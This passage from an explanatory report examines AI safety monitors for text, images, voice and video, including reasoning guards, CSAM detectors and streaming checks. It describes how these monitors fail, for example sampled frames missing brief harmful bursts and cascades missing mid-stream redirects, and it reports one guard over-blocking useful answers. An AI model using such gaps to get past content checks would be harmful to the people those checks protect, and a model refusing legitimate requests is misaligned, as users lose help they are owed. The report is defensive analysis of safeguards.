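This shortened the average answer from 280 tokens to 177 in the 7-billion-parameter version. F1 rose from 85.4% to 86.4% on prompts and from 71.8% to 72.9% on replies. Reinforcement learning without the length penalty gave almost the same accuracy but did not shorten the answers, so roughly 100 tokens of reasoning per item seem to have been unnecessary.

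ProGuard skips the imitation stage. Yu and colleagues rewarded it for correct verdicts and categories on 87,000 examples and let it develop its own way of reasoning. It used 52 tokens of reasoning on average, compared with 114 for a version that first imitated GPT-4o's reasoning. Neither version was clearly better across the five tasks tested.

ProGuard also handles harms that the policy doesn't list. During training, the researchers shuffled the harm categories in its instructions and sometimes removed the correct one. When the correct category was missing, ProGuard had to flag that none of the listed categories fitted and suggest a name for the missing one. It earned half a point for flagging the gap and up to another half for a name close to that of the removed category.

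To test whether monitors can recognize harmful content that their policy doesn't cover, researchers removed half of the categories from seven sets of harmful content. The 7-billion-parameter ProGuard detected content from the missing categories with an F1 of 57% to 68%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 15% and 43%, because it tended to force harmful content into one of the remaining categories. ProGuard was much worse at naming the missing categories, with average scores between 6 and 33 out of 100. A company could use it to find content that its policy doesn't cover, but people would still have to work out the new rule.

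### How much reasoning improves accuracy

These guards score well, but reasoning may not be the reason. GuardReasoner-Omni averaged 86.4% on prompts, while Qwen3-Omni, a general model with about four times as many parameters, averaged 62.8%. The researchers didn't train a version without reasoning, so the difference could come entirely from GuardReasoner-Omni's safety training.

Zhu, Wen and colleagues did make that comparison. They trained one version of OmniGuard on labels alone and another on labels with explanations. The table gives average F1 scores:

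| | Before safety training | Labels only | Labels and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.6% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| Images | 56.3% | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| Video | 66.5% | 79.8% | 81.4% |
| Audio | 54.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |

Labels alone added 9 to 18 points, and explanations added only 1 or 2 more. This small gain may not come from reasoning before the verdict, because the paper lists the verdict first and the explanation last in OmniGuard's output. If the model writes them in that order, the explanation can't affect the verdict, and any benefit must come from learning to write explanations during training.

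Explanations seemed to help more when the guard had to combine two kinds of input. Training on labels alone made the model less accurate than it was before any safety training on two tests that pair text with video or sound. The version trained with explanations improved on both, and on a third test with images. However, the researchers report only accuracy for these tests, as they do for tests that contain only unsafe items. A guard can score higher on an all-unsafe test by flagging more of everything.

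He et al. found that a guard can sort safe from unsafe content well without written reasoning. Across three public tests, Shieldstral, which only compares the scores for "yes" and "no", averaged 76.1%. The two versions of GuardReasoner-VL, which reason first, scored 75.5% and 70.9%, and GuardReasoner-Omni scored 67.7%.

### Choosing how to intervene

JudiAct, a guard by He and colleagues, chooses between allowing a request, answering with a warning, asking for more information and refusing. A verdict of "unsafe" alone wouldn't settle which of these a product should do. JudiAct first writes three short notes on what the picture and text establish, what condition the help depends on, and how the rules apply. For the fire extinguisher with the illegible label, the notes might record that the type is unknown, that the user has to confirm it first, and that a rule requires this check.

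The model writes the first note without seeing the rules, which should make it less likely to shape its description of the picture to suit a particular rule. It then reads all three notes alongside the original material and chooses an action. In a second stage of training, the researchers kept two notes fixed, tried two replacements for the third, and rewarded the replacement that made the correct judgements more likely.

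The table shows F1 scores for each action on 2,371 test requests. Qwen3-VL-4B is the model from which the researchers built JudiAct.

| | Qwen3-VL-4B | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | JudiAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 71.7% | 57.0% | 82.9% |
| Warn | 6.2% | 21.6% | 76.2% |
| Ask or verify | 27.4% | 0.0% | 61.3% |
| Refuse | 70.1% | 35.9% | 80.8% |

GuardReasoner-Omni had learned only to separate harmful from harmless content, so its poor results on the middle two actions are to be expected. JudiAct's gains come more from labelled examples of the four actions than from its notes. A version trained only to choose an action averaged 73.8% across the four actions, compared with 75.3% for the full method. This 1.5-point difference is close to what explanations added in OmniGuard, although the full method also included other kinds of training.

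The choice of action matters more in the answers that users receive. He and colleagues put each guard in front of the same chat model and scored the results on nine public tests. Five of these measure whether the system avoids harm, and four measure whether it also helps appropriately and takes account of context:

| | Avoiding harm | Help and context |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 76.5% | 67.2% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 92.7% | 47.8% |
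| JudiAct | 86.2% | 69.8% |

GuardReasoner-Omni prevented the most harm, but it also prevented many useful answers. Moving it after the chat model, so that it judged answers instead of requests, raised its score for help and context to 61.5% and lowered its score for avoiding harm only to 90.1%. Apparently, many of the requests it had blocked would have led to acceptable answers.

JudiAct offers a better balance, but it doesn't help everywhere. On SIUO, a set of requests whose parts are harmless alone but dangerous together, the share of answers that were both safe and useful fell from 47.3% without a guard to 43.7% with JudiAct. This is disappointing for a guard designed to judge pictures and words in context. JudiAct did improve at recognising such combinations in the researchers' own tests, so part of the difficulty may be in producing a good answer once the danger is recognised.

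### Saving the expensive check for suspicious items

Reasoning slows these monitors down. JudiAct took a median of 4.47 seconds per item on one A800, a data-centre chip, and two versions of GuardReasoner-VL took 4.92 and 5.77 seconds. OpenAI's open models are larger. OpenAI lists 117 billion parameters for *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, though the model uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token and fits on a single H100 chip. The smaller model has 21 billion parameters and responds faster.

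For biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore uses a cascade. Small, fast classifiers pick out content on the relevant topic, and Safety Reasoner examines only that content. The average cost per item is

c1 + p × c2

where c1 is the cost of the first check, c2 is the cost of the second and p is the share of items passed on. If the first check costs 1 unit, the second costs 100, and 2% of items go on to it, the average is 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units. Sending everything to the second check would cost 100.

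The saving comes at a price in recall, because the second check never sees what the first one missed. If each catches 95% of the violations that reach it, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. A company can recover some of this by lowering the first check's threshold. Suppose that doing so raises the first check's recall to 99% but passes on 10% of all items:

| | Average cost | Overall recall |
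|---|---|---|
| First check passes on 2% | 3 | 90% |
| First check passes on 10% | 11 | 94% |
| Second check examines everything | 100 | 95% |

This explains why OpenAI wants high recall from the small classifiers. Many false alarms are acceptable because Safety Reasoner can clear them, but nothing later in the cascade corrects a miss. The 90% figure may be slightly too low. If the first check tends to miss the violations that are hardest to recognise, those it passes on will be easier than average, and the second check should catch more than 95% of them.

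The image monitor examines everything that reaches the generator, so it can catch violations that the earlier prompt check let through. This takes a lot of computation, but so does generating a picture, which may make the extra computation easier to accept than in an ordinary text chat.

OpenAI also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user doesn't have to wait for the verdict. The system can still intervene if the monitor finds something unsafe. This works well when a conversation takes several turns to become harmful, but it works poorly for a single image, which the user may have saved before the verdict arrives.

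### A biological policy rewritten for images

OpenAI already had a policy for text that might help somebody make a biological weapon. Before releasing Images 2.0, it tested whether images could pose the same risk. It wrote prompts meant to produce images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, including biotoxins. A bioweapons expert examined the results and judged that, in a limited number of cases, the images were accurate enough that they could help a novice with a harmful task.

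OpenAI responded by treating the model as if it had high capability in biology, a category that calls for stronger safeguards under the company's rules for severe risks. It wrote a version of the text policy for images and had the safety reasoning model apply it to every input and output. The monitor's findings also go to the system that looks for repeated misuse by the same account.

OpenAI has not published the policy or said what it changed. A rule written for text probably needed some adaptation, because a diagram can convey a procedure through arrows, labels and the order of its panels, with almost no full sentences. A written policy also has a clear advantage over a fixed classifier here, because few dangerous biological diagrams exist to train a classifier on, and producing thousands more would itself be risky.

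OpenAI still needed images to test the monitor, so it assembled 772 that fell into the risk category. It reported that the monitor's recall and precision were comparable to those of its similar text systems, but gave no precise rates for either, so readers can't tell from the comparison how many dangerous images would get through. A set of this size could have supported a fairly exact recall figure. If all 772 images broke the policy and the monitor caught 95% of them, the margin of error would be only about 1.5 percentage points. Measuring precision would also require permissible images, and OpenAI doesn't say how many it used.

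For Images 2.5, OpenAI tested the image models' knowledge more directly. It gave each model biology questions written for language models, told it to draw a picture containing its working and a final answer, and graded only the answer. Neither model reached the threshold for high capability. This doesn't contradict the expert's earlier finding, since a model could fail difficult biology questions and still draw a useful diagram of a known procedure. OpenAI kept the image policy as a precaution. It tested the monitor on a new set of images and again described the results as comparable to those of its text systems, but disclosed neither the size of the set nor the rates.

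## Detectors for child abuse imagery and pictures of children

Possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in most of the world, so a company can't simply collect it to test a detector the way OpenAI collected 772 dangerous biological images to test its monitor. Rodriguez and colleagues add that each viewing of the images harms the children in them again.

General safeguards are also poorly suited to this harm. A safety reasoning model is most useful when a picture might be acceptable in another context, but abuse imagery has no acceptable use. OpenAI's free omni-moderation classifier has a category for sexual content involving minors, but it applies that category only to text. Blocking a photograph isn't enough either, because it may show a child who is still in danger and whom the police could find.

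### Matching copies of known images

People who trade abuse images often share old ones, and a company can recognise a copy without judging what it shows. In hash matching, software converts each confirmed illegal image into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and stores it in a list. When a user uploads a picture, the software calculates its hash the same way and checks it against the list.

An ordinary file hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. Detectors therefore often use perceptual hashes, which record broad patterns of light and dark, so that resizing a picture alters only a few bits. The software counts the positions where two hashes differ and reports a match if the count is no higher than a set tolerance T:

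distance(a, b) = number of positions where a and b differ

match if distance(a, b) ≤ T

With invented hashes of eight bits, the comparison might look like this:

| | Hash | Distance from the known image |
|---|---|---|
| Known image | 10110010 | 0 |
| Smaller copy | 10110110 | 1 |
| Unrelated picture | 00111100 | 4 |

A tolerance of 1 would catch the copy and ignore the unrelated picture. Real hashes are much longer. Meta's PDQ uses 256 bits, and two unrelated pictures typically differ in about half of them, so a detector can tolerate small changes to a picture without matching unrelated ones. A higher tolerance catches copies that have been altered more heavily, but eventually produces false matches.

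OpenAI's developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, points to PDQ and to YouTube's CSAI Match, which does the same job for video. It also recommends hash lists from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of this material. NCMEC offers lists for known CSAM, other exploitative content and AI-generated CSAM. The lists contain only fingerprints of the files, so a company can check uploads without possessing the illegal pictures.

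Hash matching can't detect an image that nobody has catalogued, which is a major limitation for image generators because nearly every picture they produce is new.

### Estimating whether a new image is illegal

For new images, companies use classifiers that score how likely a picture is to be CSAM, much like the classifiers for violence or nudity. The US nonprofit Thorn sells one as part of its product Safer. Google offers another, the Content Safety API, which ranks images and videos by how urgently a person should review them.

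A hash match is much stronger evidence than a classifier's score, because somebody has already examined the original image. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generation in 2025, it rejected uploads with a confirmed match, reported them to NCMEC and banned the account. OpenAI combined this with three other checks:

| Check | Applied to | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching through Safer | Uploads | Known CSAM |
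| Thorn's classifier | Uploads and generated images | Possible new CSAM |
| Multimodal moderation classifier | Generated images | Sexual content involving minors |
| Realistic-person classifier | Uploads | Whether a real-looking child appears |

Runway scans everything its users provide against hash databases and with a classifier for unknown CSAM. It uses further classifiers to detect attempts to create such material. It permanently bans any account that violates its prohibition on sexual content involving children.

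### From a flag to a police report

A person still needs to review flagged images. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes the system a company needs alongside its detectors. Trained reviewers assess the flagged images and decide what to do, the company records each decision, and a separate connection sends reports to NCMEC. ROOST makes free software called Coop for this purpose and argues that many small developers have never been able to afford such a system.

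Companies can combine the two kinds of detector. If a classifier flags a new image and a reviewer confirms the finding, the company can add the image's hash to a list and recognise later copies without another review. OpenAI matches uploads against both Thorn's library and images that its own child safety team has flagged. Classifiers can also reduce the amount of abuse imagery that investigators have to view, which Rodriguez and colleagues regard as protecting investigators' mental health.

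According to OpenAI, a report to NCMEC's CyberTipline may contain the illegal content and information about the user and the child. NCMEC reviews the report and sends it to a law enforcement agency. OpenAI submits supplemental reports when it has more information about the worst cases, such as those involving ongoing child abuse.

The number of reports is a poor measure of how much abuse occurs. A company may report the same user or picture more than once, and supplemental reports add to the total. ROOST also notes that a few companies send the overwhelming majority of reports to hotlines, while thousands of registered providers send few or none. Better detectors could therefore raise the number of reports even if the amount of abuse stayed the same.

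Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme in which companies exchange signals about child exploitation across platforms. The Tech Coalition, the industry group that runs Lantern, has published guidelines on what to do when evidence of exploitation turns up in an AI system. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commissioned the guidelines, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026).

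### Who can hold the images

A company can buy, collect or generate examples to train a violence classifier, but to train one for CSAM it needs lawful access to real cases. Rodriguez and colleagues say that OpenAI trained and evaluated its 2026 classifier through a partnership with NCMEC, using access-controlled data from past cases. In *Proactive Solution for CSE and CSAM Detection*, Thorn likewise tells potential customers that building an effective detector requires access to sensitive data. Thorn has a product to sell, but the small number of competitors supports its point. Rodriguez and colleagues say that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of classifiers for new CSAM, and that their makers published little about how well they worked.

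The same restrictions make it hard for outsiders to check a developer's figures. Researchers were able to run several image guards on UnsafeBench, a public test set, and discover that two studies disagreed widely about the same guard, but nobody can publish a comparable set of abuse images. ROOST describes a "tragedy of first movers", in which the legal constraints and the difficulty of evaluation discourage every company from publishing results first.

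Testing an image generator may be even harder, because a tester who checks whether a model will produce CSAM could end up possessing an illegal image if it does. OpenAI said its testing of GPT-4o's image generation followed Thorn's recommendations. It published safety scores for erotic and violent images, but its section on child safety contains no such score for abuse imagery, only results for the classifier that detects realistic people. A developer can lawfully measure how often a model produces forbidden sexual images of adults, but this is only indirect evidence about images of children.

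The law on AI-generated images is also less settled in some places than the law on photographs. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* says that many US statutes on CSAM predate synthetic media, and asks state legislatures to clarify that these statutes cover AI-generated and digitally altered material. It also recommends that the updated laws encourage safety work by responsible providers. OpenAI would benefit from such a provision, but so would anyone else who tries to test for this harm.

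### OpenAI's classifier of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released its own CSAM classifier for images, announcing it in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Organisations that OpenAI approves can use it for free. They must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, so a developer can't use the classifier only to block images automatically.

The classifier scores how likely an image is to be CSAM and separately signals whether it may be AI-generated. Newsroom America reports OpenAI's claim that no other widely available classifier has a signal for AI generation. Investigators want to distinguish photographs from AI-generated images because a photograph may lead them to a child who needs help, while a wholly synthetic image may not. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (2026) reports that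 police and nonprofits increasingly struggle to keep up with the volume. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, counted more than 8,000 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first half of 2025, up 14%, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* (2026).

If detectors score abuse separately from whether an image is AI-generated, a synthetic image can still get a high score for abuse. Reviewers can then use the second signal to decide what to examine first. But if the classifier wrongly marks a photograph as AI-generated and reviewers leave such images until last, a real child waits longer for help. An abuser can also use AI to alter a photograph of a real child, so a partly synthetic image can still contain evidence about a victim.

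OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images, while finding about as many abusive ones, also says something about the company's older tool. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, the new one would flag 520. All the abusive images that both tools found have to fit within those 520, so at least 480 or so of the old tool's flags must have been wrong. How far the false flags fall depends on how many of the 1,000 were right:

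| Abusive images among the old tool's 1,000 flags | Old false flags | New false flags | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 470 | 51% |
| 200 | 800 | 320 | 60% |
| 400 | 600 | 120 | 80% |

A reviewer would have had to open every one of those wrongly flagged pictures, so avoiding them saves considerable work in any of the three cases. But the comparison leaves out abusive images that both tools missed. It also covers only images uploaded to ChatGPT, and AiSeek notes that other services may get different results.

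Three companies tested the classifier before its release. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This measures precision, but only for high-confidence flags. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Bans also depend on the company's own rules, so this figure doesn't measure precision. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This measures recall for images that may look nothing like photographs. The results are encouraging, but they can't be averaged into an overall accuracy because they measure different things.

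### Fewer detections for images tagged as Black

OpenAI published the classifier with a model card, the *OpenAI CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (OpenAI, 2026), which describes the classifier's data, training, tests and known limitations. ROOST calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier.

The card breaks down the results by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez and colleagues pointed out that the classifier caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

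Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Even with only 100 test images tagged as Black, the margin of error around 61.3% would be about 10 percentage points. But an overall score could easily hide the gap. If a tenth of a test's images had this tag and the classifier caught 88% of the rest, its total recall would still be about 85%.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that if the test reflects real cases, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. They want OpenAI to investigate the causes and show improvement. They also credit the company for publishing the gap, since other developers of CSAM classifiers don't publish model cards and nobody can tell whether their products do better. They expect similar biases elsewhere because earlier studies found them in text moderation and image filtering. They also note that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance,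 and that classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Imagery Database, probably perform differently.

One of the five, Camille François, works at ROOST, which connected the classifier to its own software for the launch. Her affiliation is a reason to treat the article's praise with some caution, though its criticism is fairly harsh.

An earlier article in Tech Policy Press argued that a team that knows its classifier's weak spots can add other safeguards or send the difficult images to human reviewers. Human review is difficult here because the classifier doesn't flag the images it misses, so the team has no obvious way to select them. Lowering the threshold for everybody would catch more of these images but also send reviewers more innocent ones. Better training data would avoid that trade-off, but OpenAI depends on others for the data.

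The card also says that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. OpenAI warns that precision on a prepared test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, where abusive images are much rarer. It says that a score alone can't establish that an image shows abuse, so an expert still has to decide. OpenAI would like the field to have shared, independent tests, and ROOST has started a research project, led by Rebecca Portnoff, on the accuracy of CSAM detectors.

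### Sorting ordinary photographs by age

The realistic-person classifier that OpenAI built for GPT-4o in 2025 determines which rules apply to an uploaded image; it does not detect abuse. At launch, OpenAI banned edits to uploaded photographs of children. Without the ban, someone could use the editing tool to turn a harmless picture of a real child into an abusive one. Users could still create a realistic picture of a child from a written description, within OpenAI's other rules.

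OpenAI developed the classifier from one it already used to detect under-18s in Sora, its video generator. The classifier gives each upload one of three labels: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult or photorealistic child. A picture with both an adult and a child should get the "child" label, even if it is a family photograph and the user only wants to change the father's shirt.

OpenAI's test, which mixed realistic and non-realistic pictures, also measured how well the classifier recognised adults:

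| | Pictures in the test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic person of any age | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |
| Realistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Realistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The lower recall for adults fits OpenAI's decision to treat doubtful cases as children. That decision makes sense if missing a child is much worse than inconveniencing an adult. Let p be the probability that the person in a picture is a child, M the cost of missing a child and F the cost of wrongly treating an adult as one. Choosing "adult" has an expected cost of p × M, and choosing "child" has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The second is lower when

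p > F / (F + M)

If a company considers a missed child nine times as bad as an adult wrongly labelled a child, it should choose "child" whenever the probability that the person is a child is above 10%.

The classifier labelled about one adult in five as a child, judging by the figures in the table. It failed to label about 206 of the 919 adults as adults. It recognised 99% of realistic people as people, so it can have labelled at most about 20 of those adults "no person" and must have labelled most of the 206 "child". These adults make up most of the roughly 270 pictures wrongly labelled "child", and most of the remainder were probably drawings or similar images.

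One in five is a high rate for people who want to edit pictures of themselves. The rate may be lower in ordinary use if OpenAI deliberately included many young-looking adults in the test, which would be a sensible way to find mistakes. But if the error rates stayed the same and children appeared in a tenth of uploads, only a little over half of the pictures labelled "child" would show a child.

The age classifier also missed about 33 of the 1,113 children, or 3%. The ban on editing would not have applied to those pictures, although the checks for sexual content involving minors would still have run on the result. OpenAI said at launch that it would consider whether it could safely allow edits to photographs of children in the future. If it did, the sexual-content checks would have to protect every child in an uploaded photograph, instead of mainly those the classifier missed.

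## Checking speech and video as they are produced

When OpenAI's monitor rejects a finished picture, the user never sees it. But a voice assistant starts speaking before it has generated its full answer, and a live video plays while the model is still generating it. Checking the finished recording would be too late, because the user would already have heard or seen it.

### Waiting, holding back or stopping midway

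A company can wait until the whole output is ready, hold back each short piece until a check clears it, or play each piece at once and stop if the check finds a problem. Suppose a voice model produces a 20-second answer at speaking speed, each piece lasts one second and every check takes half a second:

| Approach | Wait before the user hears anything | Most harmful speech the user hears |
|---|---|---|
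| Check the whole answer first | 20.5 seconds | None |
| Hold each piece until it passes | 1.5 seconds | None |
| Play each piece while checking it | None | 1.5 seconds |

These figures assume that the check recognises the harm. The last column comes from

most harmful speech heard = L + d − b

where L is the length of a piece, d is the checking time and b is how long the system holds the sound back. If the result is negative, the user hears nothing harmful. In the last row, harm that begins at the start of a piece plays for a full second before the checker has the whole piece, and for another half-second while it works. At 150 words a minute, that is about four words.

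Four words of a long set of instructions for making a poison are probably useless, but a slur takes less than a second to say. Holding back the audio until it has been checked would keep the listener from hearing either. However, GPT-4o normally responds in about a third of a second, so an extra 1.5 seconds would make its response take nearly six times as long. The delay is shorter if the model generates speech faster than it plays, because the checker can then work ahead of the listener.

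Shorter pieces also reduce the delay, but a quarter of a second of speech often contains less than a word. The checker can reread everything said so far with each new piece, but *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), a study of harmful text, points out that this repeats a lot of computation. *SentGuard* (2026) checks text one sentence at a time as the model writes, so the checker has a complete thought to judge. However, a 15-word sentence takes about six seconds to say aloud.

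A checker could also be trained to predict harm before it appears. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, did this with a text guard called StreamGuard. They took the beginning of an answer, had four language models write four continuations each, and scored all 16 for harm. The average score became the guard's training target. If 12 continuations were fully harmful and four were harmless, the target would be 0.75, even if the opening words were harmless.

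On 813 unsafe answers, StreamGuard intervened on time in 92.6% of cases, late in 2.5% and never in 4.9%. A comparable guard that looks for harm in text already produced was on time in 89.9% and missed 7.9%. An intervention counted as on time if it came before the end of the sentence in which the harm appeared, so a reader might already have seen most of that sentence. Kavumba and colleagues tested only text, and transcribing live speech would add recognition errors and delay.

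### GPT-4o's voice detector

OpenAI created GPT-4o's preset voices with voice actors and trained the model to use only the selected voice. If a separate classifier detects a different voice as the model generates speech, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation.

OpenAI hasn't described how the classifier works inside. A common way to compare two voices is to have an encoder turn each recording into a vector that reflects the speaker more than the words, and then calculate

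similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a is the vector for the preset voice and b is the vector for the latest audio. A result near 1 means that the voices are very alike. With an invented threshold of 0.75, speech that scored 0.92 would continue and speech that scored 0.40 would end the call.

OpenAI measured the classifier over whole conversations:

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
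| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

OpenAI described the same result as catching 100% of "meaningful deviations" from the system voice. It didn't define "meaningful" numerically, but said the test included speech in other preset voices, clips in which the model used a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. All of these involve a different speaker. A gradual change in pitch or accent might be harder to detect, and the test doesn't seem to have covered it. OpenAI also didn't report how long a wrong voice plays before the classifier cuts it off.

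The precision figures are harder to interpret because OpenAI didn't say what share of the test conversations contained a wrong voice. If half did, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier ended about 4% of the normal ones. Real cases of imitation were rare even in testing, so most disconnections in ordinary use could be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged that the system disconnected more non-English conversations than necessary. Since the two precision scores hardly differ, this problem may have been worse in use than in the test.

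Checking a voice against one known preset is much easier than deciding whether an unknown voice belongs to a celebrity or a child. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) addresses the harder problem with two checks. One analyzes the recording for types of speaker and for sounds such as screams, and the other applies a text guard to a transcript. The system then combines the results according to the product's rules, so it can allow a child's voice in a bedtime story and block the same voice in sexual content.

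Kang and colleagues report that the guard is 15% more accurate than Gemini 3 judging the audio by itself, with nearly half the delay. They tested it partly on their own collection of more than 10,000 clips in 17 languages. They excluded unsafe clips that an ordinary transcript filter would have flagged, so the collection probably makes such filters look worse than they would in ordinary use.

### ChatGPT's voice safeguards in 2026

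GPT-Live replaced GPT-4o's Advanced Voice Mode as the default for ChatGPT voice in July 2026. The updated GPT-Live-1.1 has served Plus and Pro subscribers since October 15 and became available to developers in November, according to *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

GPT-Live still uses preset voices in ChatGPT, with safeguards against imitating a real person, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). OpenAI doesn't say whether those safeguards include GPT-4o's voice classifier. In September, OpenAI announced in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* that the developer version also supports custom voices. A voice check for that version would need information about which custom voices OpenAI had approved.

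GPT-4o's detector could only end the conversation, but GPT-Live's safeguards have milder options. When they detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer the model towards a better answer, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. It ends the call only in higher-risk cases. This makes false alarms less disruptive, since a user who gets an unnecessary helpline number can carry on talking. OpenAI also has monitors that can end calls about biological or chemical dangers.

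The checks have to work in a conversation without clear turns. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), two OpenAI engineers explain that GPT-Live listens and speaks continuously, while parts of the company's safety infrastructure are still built to handle separate messages from the user and the assistant. A server therefore reconstructs the messages from partial transcripts and the timing of the speech. The text of the newest message, and even the speaker it is attributed to, can change as more sound arrives.

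Checking the provisional message is fast, but that message may contain words the user didn't say. Waiting for the final version is more reliable, but the assistant may have answered by then. Uberti and Malkani describe this as a trade between freshness and certainty. The system keeps a record of both versions, though Uberti and Malkani don't specify which one the live safety checks use.

The design makes it difficult to hold speech back. Each fragment of audio has to arrive on schedule, and OpenAI moved slower work off the audio path so that delays elsewhere can't interrupt the conversation. This design suits checks that run alongside the speech and intervene when necessary. OpenAI hasn't published how fast or accurate these checks are. Its testers examined GPT-Live with these system safeguards turned off, so their findings show the effects of the model's training.

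### Runway's checks on live video

Runway faced the same problem when it prepared to release video models that generate in real time. With its older models, it checked the prompt, generated the video and checked the result before the user saw anything. McDowell (2026), in *Moderation in Real Time*, describes the replacement, which Runway had designed and tested by September 2026, ahead of those releases. It has three stages:

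1. A fast check examines the user's input.
2. During generation, the system sends frames to a classifier and halts the stream if it finds a problem.
3. A final check examines the whole video before the user can download or share it.

The company Zentropi built the classifier, CoPE-B, by adapting Google's open model Gemma 4. The model has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion at a time, so it runs about as fast as a much smaller one. A review takes less than half a second on average.

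McDowell gives the user's exposure as less than a second in one place and less than half a second in another. The longer figure seems safer to use, because half a second is the average for the review alone, and some reviews will take longer. The user may also see harmful frames before the system sends the next one for checking. If it sent a frame every half-second, exposure could approach a full second, or 24 frames of ordinary film.

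In Runway's tests, the input check stopped the worst content. Borderline requests were more likely to pass, and some produced glimpses of forbidden material, such as nudity, before the stream stopped. Runway hasn't published how often this happened or how often the system halted a harmless video.

The final check is most useful for harm that depends on sharing. A fake video of a politician taking a bribe does little damage until others see it, although its creator could still record the screen and share the recording. Generating child abuse imagery is itself harmful, so the earlier checks matter far more there.

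### Why a single frame can mislead

Runway's final check is also necessary because a frame that looks fine by itself may be part of a harmful video. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026), a safety test for video generators, gives the example of a picture of hands beside a knife. Depending on the prompt, a video that starts from this picture may show someone chopping vegetables or harming themselves.

Checking more frames doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a classifier gives each frame a score s and flags a video by its highest score:

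video score = max( s(frame 1), s(frame 2), …, s(frame n) )

The classifier gives the same result when the frames are shuffled, so it can't distinguish a video of a person climbing over a railing to safety from the same video in reverse, where the person climbs into danger. Averaging the frame scores has the same weakness.

Checking only a sample of frames can also miss harmful content. If a system checks k of N frames, the chance that it checks any part of a harmful burst lasting d frames is at most kd/N. With 10 checks in an 81-frame video, that chance is at most about 49% for a four-frame burst. *SANA-Streaming* (2026), which presents a model for editing video in real time, suggests checking frames from the beginning, middle and end, but recommends checking every frame or short clips when requirements are stricter.

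### Counting the harmful frames a viewer sees

Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, compared these approaches by counting the harmful frames shown before a guard acts. They call this number exposure:

exposure = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₖ

h₁ is the number of harmful frames in the first harmful piece, and hₖ is the number in the last piece shown before the guard stops the video. If the pieces contain 8, 12 and 12 harmful frames and the guard withholds the third, exposure is 8 + 12 = 20.

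The researchers used an open model that produces 81 frames in seven pieces, for about five seconds of video. They tested 374 unsafe requests and 225 harmless ones:

| Check | Harmful frames shown | Frames checked per harmless video | Checking time per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifier, 2 frames a second | 12.10 | 11.0 | 2.24 s |
| Image classifier, 16 frames a second | 9.36 | 80.3 | 4.55 s |
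| Video model, every piece | 0.91 | 80.1 | 1.85 s |
| Video model, suspicious pieces only | 2.35 | 5.3 | 0.56 s |

The video model processes each piece as a clip, so it can use the order of the frames. It left one-tenth as much exposure as the image classifier did at 16 frames a second, and it was faster.

The last row describes a cascade. Before each piece becomes visible, a small network reads the generator's internal state and gives the piece a suspicion score, which takes 1.8 milliseconds. If the score is high, the system holds the piece back while the video model checks it. Most pieces go straight to the viewer, so the average delay over a whole video is only 0.14 seconds. The choice of pieces matters a great deal, because checking randomly chosen pieces with about the same effort left 37.20 harmful frames.

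A text filter would have been enough for this test, since it blocked 366 of the 374 unsafe prompts and the other eight produced no harm. These prompts openly named the harmful content. On 509 requests that had an unsafe purpose or a risky subject but never named the harm, the cascade left 3.26 harmful frames, while the image classifier left 2.08 at only two frames a second. Cao and colleagues suggest that most of the harm in these videos was visible in a single frame.

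The cascade did worst when the request changed partway through, which is a serious weakness because users can redirect a scene in live video. It left 6.63 of 10.93 harmful frames, compared with 1.48 when the video model checked every piece. The small network often failed to trigger a check because the generator's internal state still reflected the harmless opening.

The video model also helped to label which frames were harmful, which could have made its results look better than they were. People therefore judged 70 complete videos independently. By their judgements, the unprotected model showed 48.6 frames after the harm began, compared with 3.1 for the cascade and 1.2 when the video model checked every piece. These results support the ranking, although all the generators tested share the same underlying design.

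### Sora 2's finished videos

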